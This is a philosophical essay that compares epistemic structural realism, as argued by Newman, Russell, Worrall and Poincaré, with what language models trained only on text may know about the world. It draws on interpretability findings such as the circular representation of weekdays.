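# Epistemic structural realism and language models: knowing relations without knowing what is related

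## Structure, relata and learning from text

Epistemic structural realism is the view in the philosophy of science that we learn from science how the unobservable parts of the world are related, but not what those parts are like in themselves. A language model that learns from text alone seems to be in a similar position with nearly everything, because it learns from descriptions how cities, colours and stars are related without ever observing them. Whether the similarity goes any deeper depends first on what "structure" means.

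The mathematician M. H. A. Newman, in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), explained structure with the example of a group of people, some of whom know each other. In a drawing of the group, each dot represents a person, and a line joins two dots whenever those two people are acquainted. The drawing and the group have the same structure, even though dots don't look like people and a pencil line is nothing like an acquaintance. Structure is the pattern in which a relation holds among things, whatever the things and the relation are like in themselves. The things that stand in a relation are called its relata, which here are the people in the group and the dots in the drawing.

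For Newman, two systems have the same structure if their members can be paired one to one so that two members of one system are related exactly when their partners in the other are. Mathematicians call such a pairing an isomorphism. For example, a group of people related by acquaintance has the same structure as a diagram of dots joined by lines if each person can be paired with a different dot, with no dots left over, so that two people are acquainted exactly when a line joins their dots.

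One of Newman's cases is a society of four. A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A, and the remaining two pairs are strangers. Four dots on a circle, each joined to its neighbours, map this society. They could not map a group in which one person knew everybody and the other three knew only that person, because each dot has two lines and the popular person needs three. The map therefore carries information about the group. However, an unlabelled map does not show which dot is A, because eight of the 24 ways to assign four names to the dots respect the acquaintances. It also does not show whether the lines stand for acquaintance or for something else, such as borders between four countries.

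A collection has a structure only with respect to some relation. The same four people form a ring by acquaintance and a single file by age. (Newman built an objection on this, that to know a structure without knowing which relation has it is to know almost nothing.)

Newman was criticising Bertrand Russell, who had argued in 1927 that physics gives us only the structure of the external world. Newman likened such knowledge to what one could tell a blind man about a picture. The modern debate reaches the same idea from scientific realism, the view that we should believe in the unobservable things, such as electrons, that our best theories describe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) sets out two opposing arguments in that debate. According to the no-miracles argument, a theory's predictive success would be a miracle if the theory were not at least roughly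 true. According to the pessimistic induction, successful theories of the past proved false, so present ones probably will too. For example, nineteenth-century physicists predicted the behaviour of light very well from a theory of vibrations in a solid ether, but physicists have since dropped the ether. John Worrall proposed structural realism in 1989 to respect both arguments, reasoning that the structure of the old theory had survived this change.

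The philosopher James Ladyman later distinguished two forms of the position. Epistemic structural realism says that we can know the structure of the unobservable world but not the nature of the things that have it. Ontic structural realism says that structure is fundamental, so there are no hidden natures to know. "Nature" here means what a thing is like apart from its place in a structure, and philosophers dispute whether the two are distinct. Some defenders of the epistemic form state it with a Ramsey sentence, which rewrites a theory by replacing each theoretical term with "there is something that…".

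### How a text-trained system learns

A text-trained system is a language model trained on text alone, without images, sensors or action in the world. Like other language models, it is a neural network, which *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes as layers of simple units with weighted connections between them. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "statistical relationship" might split into "stat", "istical" and "relationship" (Williams, 2025, *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*).

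Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes a probability for each possible next token, P(token_i | token_1, …, token_(i−1)). During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make the token that actually followed more probable. For example, it raises the probability of "be" after "To be or not to". The corpus often contains trillions of words, and by the end of training the network is good at continuing almost any kind of text. Developers usually add a later stage in which people rank the model's answers. Apart from those rankings, the network receives only text.

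Each layer represents a token, in its context, as a list of numbers called activations. A layer with n units yields n numbers, which specify a point in n-dimensional space. The points for two inputs can therefore be close together or far apart, and the step from one to the other has a direction. A model's activation geometry is the pattern of distances and directions among its internal states for different inputs. Williams notes that "country", "town" and "city" might fall in one cluster, and "income", "payment" and "costs" in another some way off. Directions can also match relations. An early finding, from 2013, was that the step from "man" to "woman" was roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen".

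A structural correspondence is a mapping from a model's internal states to things outside it that preserves a pattern of relations, exactly or approximately. The relations inside the model can differ from those outside, just as pencil lines between Newman's dots can represent acquaintance between people. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) describes a case very like Newman's ring, though this parallel is an inference that the paper does not make. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, two fairly small models, the activations for the seven days of the week lie around a circle in calendar order. "Comes the day after" in the calendar corresponds to "is the next point round" in the model. When the researchers intervened on these circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they found evidence that the models use them for calendar arithmetic, such as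 working out which day comes two days after Monday.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found, mainly from tests on Llama-3.1-8B, that the days on the circle behave as seven separate states. Engels and colleagues had reported signs that the circle tracks time continuously, so that a point between Monday and Tuesday might mean something like late on Monday. In the later tests, adding a clock time to the prompt moved a day's point by at most 6.3 degrees round the circle, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Pushing the activations along the circle had almost no effect on the hour that the model predicted. The curve between the days is one that researchers fitted. It resembles the line from A to B in Newman's ring, where the points along the line do not stand for people.

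Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the circles to counts of which words occur near each other. They compare how often two words appear together, P_ij, with how often they would do so by chance, P_i × P_j. For months, this ratio depends, to a good approximation, only on how far apart the two months are in the year. They prove that, when this holds, a simple model that learns only from such counts will place each month by the cosine and sine of its position in the year, which makes a circle. Historical years, which do not repeat, make a curved line.

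*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) uses counts alone to derive the circle of months from a modest sample of Wikipedia, about 17 million words, after excluding the verb "may". The circle remained even when Karkada and colleagues deleted every sentence in which two months appear together, because many other words also vary with the season. A month's place in the geometry thus depends on its relations to much of the vocabulary, and the text need not state that March comes before April.

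To check a correspondence with something outside language, researchers need independent measurements of that thing. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, used the night sky. They took 188 objects, mostly bright stars and constellations, and put each name into 25 prompts that asked what lies near it without mentioning coordinates. They reduced the resulting activations to the few directions in which they vary most, and fitted a linear formula from those directions to the true positions on the celestial sphere. Because a formula with enough adjustable numbers could match almost anything, they left one object out of each fit and tested how well the formula predicted its position. In six of the seven models, the lowest median error was between 12 and 21 degrees. A random guess would typically miss by 90 degrees, and a constellation has a radius of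 about 10 to 15 degrees.

So the activations do mirror the sky coarsely, but it is less clear what the mirroring is for. The signal was weak when the prompts concerned anything other than nearness, and the models can give coordinates far more accurately than the sphere in their activations would allow. When asked directly, one model placed over 70 per cent of the objects to within a degree. Berdnikov and Liokumovich leave the sphere's role as an open question. Williams argues that a correspondence which plays no role is not a representation, since correspondences are easy to find and many are accidental. Representation requires an exploited correspondence, one that a system uses and that explains why it succeeds at a task. By that standard, the case for representation is currently stronger for the weekday circle than for the sphere.

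Most leading models are no longer limited to text. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists images, audio and video among the model's inputs, and so does the *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) for a newer model that produces video. A model trained only on text is now a special case, but it helps isolate what can be learned from the relations in text. Whatever such a model has learned about colour came from the people who wrote its training text, most of whom had seen colours. When a model is also trained on images, it is hard to say how much the relations in the text contributed.

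### Three meanings of "without relata"

The claim that a system knows relations without relata could mean that it does not know which things the relations hold between. Someone with the unlabelled map of four dots is in this position even if the four people are old friends, because they cannot tell which dot stands for which person.

Not knowing what is related could also mean not knowing the nature of the related things. Epistemic structural realists mean this kind of ignorance, which is compatible with knowing which things are being talked about. A physicist who talks about electrons means electrons, but if epistemic structural realism is right, the physicist does not know what an electron is like apart from its relations.

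Not knowing what is related could also mean never having perceived the related things. Newman's blind man has not seen the picture, but he may know exactly which picture it is because it hangs in his own hall.

A text-trained system has never perceived what its training text describes. That much is true by definition. Whether it also fails to know which things are meant, or what they are like, needs a separate argument, and the physicist's case shows why: nobody has perceived an electron either. There is a difference, though, that could damage the comparison. The physicist sees the instruments and is ignorant only of what lies behind them, while for a text-trained system tables and chairs are as far out of sight as electrons. (Both points are inferences from the definitions above and come from no source.)

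No established work seems to defend the comparison between epistemic structural realism and language models under that name, but two recent papers come near it. Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, applies structural realism to language models to support a different claim, that the mark of a true statement is its stability across changes of circumstance, not its probability in the training data. Ladyman and Nefdt (2026), in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, argue that language models can capture the modal structure of natural language, roughly the pattern of what is possible and necessary in it. They discuss what linguists can learn from the models and leave open what the models themselves know about the world. The case for the comparison therefore has to draw on writers who each hold part of it.

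If a system trained on text has learned how things are related, what does it know about the things themselves, and do the arguments for and against epistemic structural realism apply to it? One answer, which follows the structural realist's account of our own knowledge, is that the system knows the structure of the world but not the relata. A more sceptical answer is that it knows only text, and that the structure it has learned is a structure of words. A third is that its words refer to things in the world, even if it has not perceived them, because the people who described those things were in contact with them and reference can pass from those people to the system.

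## How Worrall and Russell argued that only structure is known

Philosophers have reached epistemic structural realism both from the history of physics and from perception. In 1989, John Worrall asked how much of a successful theory survives when another replaces it. Bertrand Russell had asked in 1927 how much people can infer about the causes of what they see and hear.

The two starting points also lead to different limits on what we can know. Frigg and Votsis (2011), in *Everything you always wanted to know about structural realism*, distinguish a direct form of the view from an indirect one. In the direct form, we know thermometers and rabbits well enough, but we know only the structure of things we cannot observe with the unaided senses, such as neutrinos. In the indirect form, we have direct access only to our own perceptions, so we know only the structure of rabbits too. Worrall's argument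 needs only the direct form, while Russell's leads to the indirect one.

### Worrall and the theory of light

Worrall accepted the no-miracles argument only when a theory successfully predicted some general type of phenomenon that nobody had written into it. A theory deserves no credit for fitting a fact that its authors wrote into it. Someone who believes that God created the earth six thousand years ago can add that God created it with fossils already in the rocks. The belief then fits every fossil, but the fit is unsurprising because the fossils were the reason for the addition.

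Augustin-Jean Fresnel's wave theory of light had success of this kind. In 1818 he entered it for a prize at the French Academy of Sciences. One of the judges, Siméon Denis Poisson, noticed that if Fresnel was right, the shadow of a small round disc should have a bright spot at its centre. Poisson thought this absurd, but another judge, François Arago, did the experiment and found the spot.

Yet Fresnel was wrong about what light is, since he thought it was a vibration in a solid ether. After James Clerk Maxwell's work in the 1860s, physicists came to think of light as a vibration in an electromagnetic field, and they later concluded that the field needs no solid to carry it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the general argument that Larry Laudan built on such cases in 1981. If there is no ether, a theory about the ether is not even approximately true. But the ether theory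 correctly predicted new phenomena, so the success of our present theories does not prove that they are approximately true.

Worrall's answer was to ask which part of Fresnel's theory had been right. When a beam of light strikes a sheet of glass, some of it bounces off and the rest goes in. Fresnel worked out how much bounces off. The answer depends on the angle i at which the beam arrives, the angle r at which it continues inside the glass (both measured from the perpendicular to the surface), and the light's polarisation, which is the direction of its vibration. If R is the amplitude of the reflected wave as a fraction of the incoming one, then, apart from a sign that disappears on squaring:

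R = sin(i − r) / sin(i + r), for vibrations at right angles to the plane in which the beams lie

R = tan(i − r) / tan(i + r), for vibrations within that plane

The fraction of the light's energy that the glass reflects is R².

When a beam of light strikes glass with a refractive index of 1.5 at 45 degrees, the law of refraction gives sin r = sin 45° / 1.5 = 0.471, so r is about 28.1 degrees. This makes i − r 16.9 degrees and i + r 73.1 degrees. The first formula gives R = 0.290 / 0.957 = 0.303, and squaring this gives the share of the energy reflected, 9.2 per cent. The second gives R = 0.303 / 3.297 = 0.092, or 0.85 per cent. A physicist who believes in the ether and one who has never heard of it will calculate the same two percentages, and measurements with a light meter will match them.

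The agreement goes deeper than the final formulas, as the derivation of the first one shows. Let the incoming wave have amplitude 1 and let T be the amplitude of the wave that enters the glass. For Fresnel, amplitude was the distance that the ether moves. The ether does not tear at the surface, so it must move equally far on both sides:

1 + R = T

The energy that arrives must also equal the energy that leaves. If the ether is denser in glass, as Fresnel assumed, this means:

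(1 − R²) sin r cos i = T² sin i cos r

Dividing this equation by the one before it leaves:

(1 − R) sin r cos i = T sin i cos r

Fresnel's sine formula follows from the divided equation and 1 + R = T. In Maxwell's theory, amplitude is the strength of the electric field. The electric field along the surface must be the same on both sides, which gives 1 + R = T again. The magnetic field along the surface must also be the same on both sides, which gives the divided equation. So Fresnel and Maxwell solve the same pair of equations but disagree about what R and T measure.

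Worrall concluded that Fresnel had misidentified what vibrates but had found the right relations among the vibrations. He wrote, in a passage the encyclopedia quotes, that the continuity between the theories "is one of form or structure, not of content". If so, Fresnel's theory succeeded because it had the structure of light right, and its success was no miracle. The pessimistic induction still counts against any account of what light is, but not against the equations. Frigg and Votsis report that Votsis has since argued for the same division without relying on the history. To derive a prediction, a physicist needs the mathematics and a link from some of its quantities to things we can observe. The prediction does not depend on what the other quantities are in themselves, so a successful test is no evidence of what they are.

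Other realists have tried to save more than structure. Stathis Psillos argues that when Fresnel wrote "ether" he was referring to the electromagnetic field, since the field produced the effects he was explaining. On this account, Fresnel was referring to something real but had some false beliefs about it. Laudan objected that an earlier, similar proposal made reference too easy. If a word refers to whatever causes the phenomena it was introduced to explain, then Aristotle, writing about the natural motion of falling bodies, was referring to motion along the straightest paths in curved spacetime. Worrall thought the whole project missed the point, and he seems to be right. Even if "ether" referred to the field, Fresnel thought the field was an elastic solid, and his theory succeeded despite that mistake.

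Worrall conceded that Fresnel's case is unusual, because his equations passed into Maxwell's theory intact. More often an old equation survives only as a limiting case of a new one. For example, Isaac Newton's formula for momentum is mass times velocity, mv. In Einstein's theory of relativity it is mv / √(1 − v²/c²), where c is the speed of light. At the speed of the earth in its orbit, about 30 kilometres per second, the two formulas differ by five parts in a billion. At 60 per cent of the speed of light, Einstein's value is 25 per cent larger. The formulas disagree at every speed except zero, so Newton's equation is strictly false and survives only as an approximation. Worrall can therefore claim only that successful theories have the structure of the world approximately right, within the range where people have tested them.

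The idea of shared structure becomes looser still in cases without equations. Before the end of the eighteenth century, chemists explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston, which does not exist. According to the encyclopedia, these chemists nevertheless treated burning, breathing and the conversion of metals to powder by heat as one kind of process, and the smelting of ore as its reverse. Antoine Lavoisier kept this grouping when he replaced phlogiston with oxygen. This continuity is real but much weaker than the survival of an equation that yields 9.2 per cent.

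Scientists might also keep old equations because they are convenient. Stemeroff (2022) notes that one could easily attribute the retention of structure to scientific practice, unless the retained structure marks some sense in which both theories accurately represent the same reality. The history alone does not settle why the equations were kept, and Worrall relies on the no-miracles argument to get from "physicists kept the equations" to "the equations describe the world".

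Critics such as Colin Howson say that argument commits the base-rate fallacy, which is to judge how probable something is without considering how common it is to begin with. Suppose that one theory in a thousand is true, that true theories always succeed, and that 1 per cent of false ones succeed by luck. Then about eleven theories in a thousand succeed, and only one of those is true. Nobody knows the real proportions. Worrall (2012) replied in *Miracles and structural realism* that the fallacy arises only if one formalises the argument inappropriately, and that the intuition behind it is untouched. He may be right, but it is hard to know how much weight to give such an intuition against a long list of discarded theories.

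### Poincaré on the objects that nature hides

Worrall credited the view to the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who had used the same example almost ninety years earlier. In *Science and Hypothesis* (1902), Poincaré was answering people who saw one theory after another collapse and declared science bankrupt. He replied that Fresnel's equations are as true after Maxwell as before, because they express relations and the relations are still there. Physicists now call "electric current" what they once called "motion", but these are only names for images that stand in for the "real objects which Nature will hide for ever from our eyes". We can know only the relations between those objects. In a later chapter, Poincaré wrote that it would be unreasonable to ask a mathematical theory for the real nature of things.

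Poincaré found a more striking case in the theory of heat. In the 1820s, Sadi Carnot worked out a law about the efficiency of steam engines while thinking of heat as a fluid that nothing can create or destroy. Physicists abandoned Carnot's ideas when they found that engines turn heat into work. Then Rudolf Clausius went back to them, removed the mistakes, and obtained the second law of thermodynamics. Poincaré compared this to cutting dead branches off a tree.

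Some of the dead branches were themselves relations, however. Poincaré says that Carnot's theory contained inexact relations as well as true ones. A structural realist therefore cannot simply trust the structure of a successful theory, and needs some way to tell which relations will last before a Clausius comes along to sort them. (This is an inference from Poincaré's example. He did not present it as a difficulty.)

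Poincaré was also less clear than Worrall about whether objects have a nature beyond their relations. If nature hides the real objects, as he says, there is something about them that we don't know. But a few pages later he calls questions that go beyond relations "illusory and devoid of meaning", which sounds more like ontic structural realism. The encyclopedia describes him as a follower of Kant who held that we can know things in themselves indirectly, through their relations. Jean Perrin's experiments later persuaded Poincaré that atoms exist, but he kept his Kantian views. The two are compatible, because one can believe in atoms and still think that we learn from science only how they are related.

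In *The Value of Science* Poincaré gave another argument, based on language. Frigg and Votsis reconstruct it as follows. Public knowledge has to be something that one person can pass to another in words. I cannot pass on my experience of two shades of green, but I can tell you that one is darker than the other. I cannot pass on my experience of the darkness either, only that the relation holds and has a certain form. For example, if one shade is darker than a second and the second is darker than a third, then the first is darker than the third. W. V. Quine later imagined sending a man into a room we have not seen and having him report back. Quine argued that because the man cannot hand over his perceptions, his words give us only the structure of what is in the room.

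Of the arguments for structural realism, this one best fits a text-trained system, which has only such reports. That comparison is an inference, and neither philosopher made it. But as Frigg and Votsis point out, the argument shows at most that any public knowledge we have of the world is structural, and a further premise is needed to show that we have any. It also assumes that words carry only structure, yet when Quine's man says "chair", the word relies on his listeners already knowing what chairs are like.

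### Russell's argument from perception

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Russell used "percept" for what a person is directly aware of in perceiving, such as a patch of colour or a noise. A percept comes at the end of a chain of causes that runs from an object through air or light to the sense organs and the brain. We infer everything we believe about the earlier parts of the chain from the percept. Russell relied on two principles to make that inference.

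The first principle, which Psillos named the Helmholtz-Weyl principle, is that different percepts have different causes. If you see a red patch beside a green one, the light reaching your eye from the two patches must differ in some way. The second, which Frigg and Votsis call the mirroring relations principle, is that relations among percepts correspond to relations among their causes and have the same logical properties. A logical property is one that we can state without mentioning any particular relation. Transitivity is an example: if a relation holds between a and b and between b and c, it also holds between a and c.

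Musical pitch illustrates the inference. Notes form a series from low to high, so by Russell's principles the disturbances in the air that cause them must also form a series with respect to some characteristic. We cannot conclude that one disturbance is higher than another in the way that the notes sound higher. Physicists call this characteristic frequency and can measure it, but frequency is only the number of times per second that something repeats, which is again structure.

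Similarly, Russell says a physicist may not use "the blueness of blue" but may use its difference from red or yellow. If one person saw red wherever others see green, and green wherever they see red, nobody would ever find out, and it would do no harm. But a simple test would reveal someone who saw a single colour where others see two.

Russell largely took the second principle for granted, since his aim was to work out what it implies, but he offered some support for it using the example of recording machines. Suppose a dictaphone records a conversation while you listen, and you then play the record back. What you hear has the same structure as what you remember hearing the first time. This happens whenever the machine works, so it is not chance, and the record must have that structure too, although a groove in wax is nothing like a voice. The machine could have stood anywhere near the speakers,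 so events with the structure of the conversation must occur throughout the space around them, even where nobody was listening.

Frigg and Votsis add an evolutionary defence. If the same tiger produced a different percept every time it appeared, no animal could learn to run from it. This is good evidence that percepts track differences that matter to survival, but much weaker evidence that they mirror the relations that interest physicists.

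Russell knew that the correspondence is also imperfect. A man half a mile away looks the same whether or not he frowns, and two glasses of water can look identical even if one of them will give you typhoid. So although different percepts indicate different causes, we can't infer identical causes from identical percepts. Russell called two systems "semi-similar" when the matching between them is many-to-one in this way, and he thought this made all inference in physics somewhat precarious. According to Frigg and Votsis, the Helmholtz-Weyl principle on its own is too weak to show that percepts and causes have the same structure. The mirroring principle is strong enough but more disputable, and Psillos has attacked Russell's argument at this point.

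Russell therefore concluded that we should adopt "complete agnosticism as regards all but its mathematical properties" towards the physical world. He did not claim that the world is very unlike our experience, since that would be a claim to know its nature. He even thought that percepts are physical events in the brain, and the only part of the physical world whose quality we know. Russell wrote that a blind man can know the whole of physics. Sighted people also know what it is like to see, but that knowledge is not part of physics.

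Russell's version seems to suit the comparison with language models better than Worrall's because Russell puts tables and chairs, as well as electrons, among the things that we know only by their structure. But it also seems to suit the comparison less well in that Russell's knower starts from something whose quality is familiar. Both points are inferences. The blind man has sounds and textures, and instruments that click or move under his fingers connect his knowledge of light to them. It is not obvious what familiar quality a system that receives only tokens could start from.

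### Grover Maxwell and the Ramsey sentence

If we have direct knowledge only of percepts, it is hard to see how the word "electron" could mean anything to us. The philosopher Grover Maxwell, who introduced the term "structural realism" in 1968, followed Russell in answering that we can refer to things we have never encountered by describing them, just as we can talk about the tallest person in Peru without having met them. The description must use only terms we already understand. Maxwell showed how such a description works using a device that Frank Ramsey had invented in 1929.

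Write a theory as one long statement Π, in which O₁ to Oₙ are terms for things we observe and T₁ to Tₘ are theoretical terms:

Π(O₁, …, Oₙ; T₁, …, Tₘ)

To form its Ramsey sentence, replace each theoretical term with a variable and put "there is" (written ∃) in front for each one:

∃t₁ … ∃tₘ Π(O₁, …, Oₙ; t₁, …, tₘ)

A toy theory of static electricity needs only two lines:

1. Every glass rod that someone has just rubbed with silk is positively charged.
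2. Any two positively charged things swing apart when they hang side by side.

Let G mean "is a glass rod that someone has just rubbed with silk", P "is positively charged" and S "swings apart from, when hung side by side". In symbols, where ∀ means "for every", the theory is:

∀x (Gx → Px)

∀x ∀y ((Px & Py & x ≠ y) → Sxy)

We can observe rubbing and swinging, so only P has to go. The Ramsey sentence is:

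∃X [∀x (Gx → Xx) & ∀x ∀y ((Xx & Xy & x ≠ y) → Sxy)]

In words, there is some property X that every freshly rubbed glass rod has, and any two things with that property swing apart. The word "charge" is gone, but we can still predict that two freshly rubbed rods will swing apart. This works only if a single "there is" governs both lines. If each line had its own, we would have no reason to think that the property rubbed rods share is the same one that makes things swing apart, and we would lose the prediction. All we learn about charge from the theory is how it connects the rubbing to the swinging.

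Frigg and Votsis go further with their own toy law, that bodies with opposite charges attract. They also replace the word for attraction, which leaves only the claim that there are two properties and a relation such that anything with the first property stands in that relation to anything with the second. This claim is as close as one can get to pure structure, but it has almost no content, and Newman's objection starts from that problem.

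A Ramsey sentence still commits us to unobservable things, because it is true only if something fits its description. Maxwell therefore remained a realist about electrons and was modest only about how much we know of them. Demopoulos and Friedman, in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter* (1985), credit him with noticing that Russell's book already contains the essentials of this approach. In their reading, Russell in 1927 would have accepted the Ramsey sentence as the proper statement of our scientific knowledge. On this view, we know both the quality and the structure of percepts, but only the structure of everything else.

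It is less clear that Ramsey sentences help with Worrall's problem. As James Ladyman has argued, a theory's Ramsey sentence is about exactly the same things as the theory itself. If Fresnel's theory needs an elastic solid, its Ramsey sentence needs something that behaves like one, and there is no such thing in space. To say what survived of Fresnel's theory, one still has to pick out the equations that mattered and discard the solid, and the Ramsey sentence does not do this.

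### How much remains unknown

The encyclopedia distinguishes three versions of epistemic structural realism, which range from a mild to a drastic reading of "we know only structure." The example of two electrons that repel each other shows how they differ.

In the mildest version, we know the properties of electrons and the relations between them, but not the individuals that have these properties. We know that something has a certain mass and charge and that it repels other things like it. We don't know what it is apart from that, though many people would consider this a minor gap in our knowledge.

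A stronger version adds that we do not know intrinsic properties, which are the properties a thing has regardless of what else exists. We know what charged things do to one another, but not what charge is in itself. We still know that electrons repel each other and what repelling is. Elie Zahar, a philosopher who worked with Worrall, holds a view this strong. Frank Jackson comes close when he writes that "we know next to nothing about the intrinsic nature of the world".

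Russell's version, which Rudolf Carnap shared in the 1920s, is the strongest. It holds that we do not even know what repelling is. We know only that the electrons stand in some relation and that this relation has certain logical properties, for example that it holds in both directions if it holds in one. Frigg and Votsis therefore warn that a popular summary of structural realism, that we know the relations but not the objects, is misleading. A realist who says that mercury is denser than iron claims to know what "denser than" means. For Russell, we know only the form of the relation, such as its transitivity, and are as ignorant of its nature as we are of mercury's.

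Such knowledge is limited but still has some value, even if we only have a list of the things a term applies to. In an example Frigg and Votsis borrow from Quine, every creature with a heart has a kidney, and vice versa, so we could not tell from a complete list of these creatures whether the term meant "creature with a heart" or "creature with a kidney". But we could rule out "creature with a pharynx", because some flatworms have a pharynx and no heart.

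The comparison with language models changes according to the strength that one has in mind. Suppose that a text-trained system has learned from its training text that Marseille is south of Paris. On the stronger of the two milder versions, it could know that the one city is south of the other without knowing what either city is like. On Russell's version, it would know only that the two stand in some transitive relation that never holds in both directions, and "south of" would be as blank to it as "Marseille". (This application is an inference and comes from none of these philosophers.)

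## The view that text-trained systems know structure but not relata

On this view, a text-trained system learns how things in the world are related but not what any of them is like. The best model for this view is Newman's summary of Russell. Newman wrote that what we know about things we do not perceive is "the kind of things a blind man could be told about a picture".

Suppose a friend tells the blind man that the picture has a red patch at the top, a purple one in the middle and a blue one at the bottom, and that purple is also between red and blue in colour. The blind man can work out that the red patch is above the blue one, and that red is more like purple than like blue. He could answer many questions about the picture without knowing what red looks like.

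A text-trained system has only the friend's side of such conversations, though it has trillions of words of it. The table compares it with the blind man and with the perceiver in Russell's theory. (The comparison is an inference, since Russell and Newman were writing about people.)

| | Blind man | Russell's perceiver | Text-trained system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of reach | The colours on the canvas | The nature of whatever causes percepts | The nature of everything the text describes |
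| Received | A friend's words, besides sounds and textures | Percepts, whose quality the perceiver knows | Tokens |
| Inferred | The arrangement of the patches | The structure of the causes | The relations among the things described |
| Who has better access | The friend | Nobody | The describers, who wrote the text |

Russell's knower and a language model make similar inferences. Newman illustrated Russell's inference with a large white screen on which a red pattern appears wherever someone treats a small portion. If the fragments all fit a set of concentric circles, it is reasonable to infer that the circles are complete, even if nobody can treat the rest of the screen. The fragments stand for our percepts, and the untreated parts for events that nobody perceives. A language model is similarly trained on a small sample of what people could truly write, and has to predict the rest. *Is Structure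 Not Enough* recounts that Russell thought it reasonable to assume that percepts have external causes but did not expect a proof.

Russell's perceiver knows what a patch of red looks like, and a token has no comparable quality. Russell's inference doesn't use that quality, however, since his physicist may use the difference between blue and red but not how blue looks. A creature whose percepts had no quality at all would arrive at the same physics if it could tell them apart and keep track of their relations. A text-trained system can tell tokens apart and keep track of their order. By Russell's standard, then, it has everything we use to learn about the rest of the world, though it lacks what we know about our own experience.

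A text-trained system is more like the blind man than like Russell's perceiver, because other people have access to what it lacks. Most people who describe colours have seen them, whereas nobody has a better view of the causes of percepts than Russell's perceiver does. This helps the view in one way, since the relations were written down by people who could check them against the things related. But it also makes the system's ignorance less deep than the kind that interests structural realists, because a developer can give a model a camera, while nobody can show a physicist the nature of an electron.

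Of the three versions of epistemic structural realism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Russell's, which is the strongest, fits best. On the milder versions, the system would have to know what "south of" means. The blind man knows this from walking and touching, but for a text-trained system "south" is one more token. There are a few exceptions, because text contains examples of some relations. Tokens come before and after one another, they repeat, and some lists are longer than others. The system could therefore know order, sameness and number at first hand, and know "older than" as something that behaves like order. (This assignment is also an inference.)

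The system knows very little in Russell's version, only the logical form of relations, but that knowledge can be tested. If Ann is Ben's parent, then Ben is Ann's child, and Ann's parent is Ben's grandparent. A system that could not draw such conclusions would not know even that form.

### From patterns of words to the structure of the world

*Recent advances in natural language processing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the simplest answer to the sceptical claim that a system trained on text learns only the structure of the text. The post argues that relations between words mirror relations between things, since language would not work otherwise. Modelling is also transitive: if x models y and y models z, then x models z. A good enough statistical model of words is therefore also a model of the world.

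Transitivity holds for exact isomorphisms. If each state in the model has its own word and each word its own thing, and both pairings preserve the relations, then the pairing of states with things preserves them too. Transitivity can fail for approximate matches. Suppose that distances inside a model correlate at 0.8 with distances between words in usage, and that those correlate at 0.8 with distances between the things. The correlation between the model and the things could be as low as 0.28, and if both figures were 0.7 it could be zero. The general argument therefore makes a match with the world plausible, but researchers still have to measure it case by case, as they did with the night sky.

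*Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025) gives a fuller argument. Models are too small to memorise more than a fraction of their training text, so they have to become good at guessing, which requires a world model. Søgaard uses this term for anything that can be represented as a graph of concepts, provided that it covers a large share of everyday concepts and people can recognise many of its relations. For example, to infer from "she bought a car" that she bought a vehicle, a model needs a link from cars to vehicles.

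Søgaard then argues that such graphs capture more than the habits of one language. Researchers have trained models separately on two languages and extracted a bilingual dictionary from them without using any translated pairs. They could do this because the two models' activations had nearly the same geometry.

A made-up example with three words shows how to translate words using shape alone. In an English model, let the distance from "dog" to "wolf" be 1, from "dog" to "car" 4, and from "wolf" to "car" 4.5. In a German model with three unknown words, let the distance from X to Z be 1, from X to Y 4, and from Y to Z 4.5. X and Z must be the dog and the wolf in some order, since no other pair is so close, which makes Y the car. X is nearer to the car than Z is, so X is the dog. This method doesn't require comparing any English word with a German one. Søgaard calls this second-order similarity,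 meaning that the patterns are alike even if the items in them are not.

The method depends on the distances being uneven. If all three were equal, any of the six ways to pair the words would fit equally well, just as eight labellings fit Newman's ring of four acquaintances. A vocabulary of many thousands of words is much less regular than a ring, so the distances between its words can determine far more of the pairing.

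Søgaard concludes that models have learned more than how words relate to one another, because otherwise nobody could extract the dictionary. This seems too strong for a single model, because the person extracting the dictionary has both geometries, while the English model alone has no German words to match. The result does show that a text-trained system contains a map detailed enough for someone with a second map to work out what its points stand for. Søgaard allows for this by distinguishing weak reference, to another representation of the world, from strong reference, to the world itself, and he claims evidence only for the weak kind. He still goes beyond the structural view, because he also thinks models can refer to things through their links with people.

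Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, come closer to the structural view. Søgaard reads them as holding that models learn how expressions relate to one another but not what those expressions refer to. But their claim is about meaning, and by itself it does not settle whether the relations a model has learned are also relations in the world.

Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, object that an earlier version of Søgaard's argument neglects the difference between language as people use it and the inert sequences of symbols stored on hard drives and in library books. They may be right that stored text means nothing by itself, but the structural view requires only that the pattern survives storage. The wax groove of Russell's dictaphone, for example, is also inert, yet it preserves the structure of the recorded conversation.

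### When a correspondence counts

Even a close match with the world may be an accident. Williams imagines that the distances between points in the activation space of a frog's brain happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. The frog does not represent the asteroids, because they have no bearing on anything it does.

This is why Williams requires an exploited correspondence. Following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, he separates two conditions. The first is causal sensitivity, which means that later processing responds to the relation. If the neurons in someone's brain differed slightly in hue, the hues might match some pattern in the person's surroundings, but nothing in the brain responds to a neuron's hue. The second is success relevance, which means that the system must do better at its task the more closely its internal pattern matches the external one. Place cells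 in a rat's brain may meet both conditions. Each is most active when the rat is in a particular spot, and cells for neighbouring spots strongly excite one another. On several models of route planning, the rat finds a short path by tracing these links before it moves, and the path is good only if the links match the layout of the ground.

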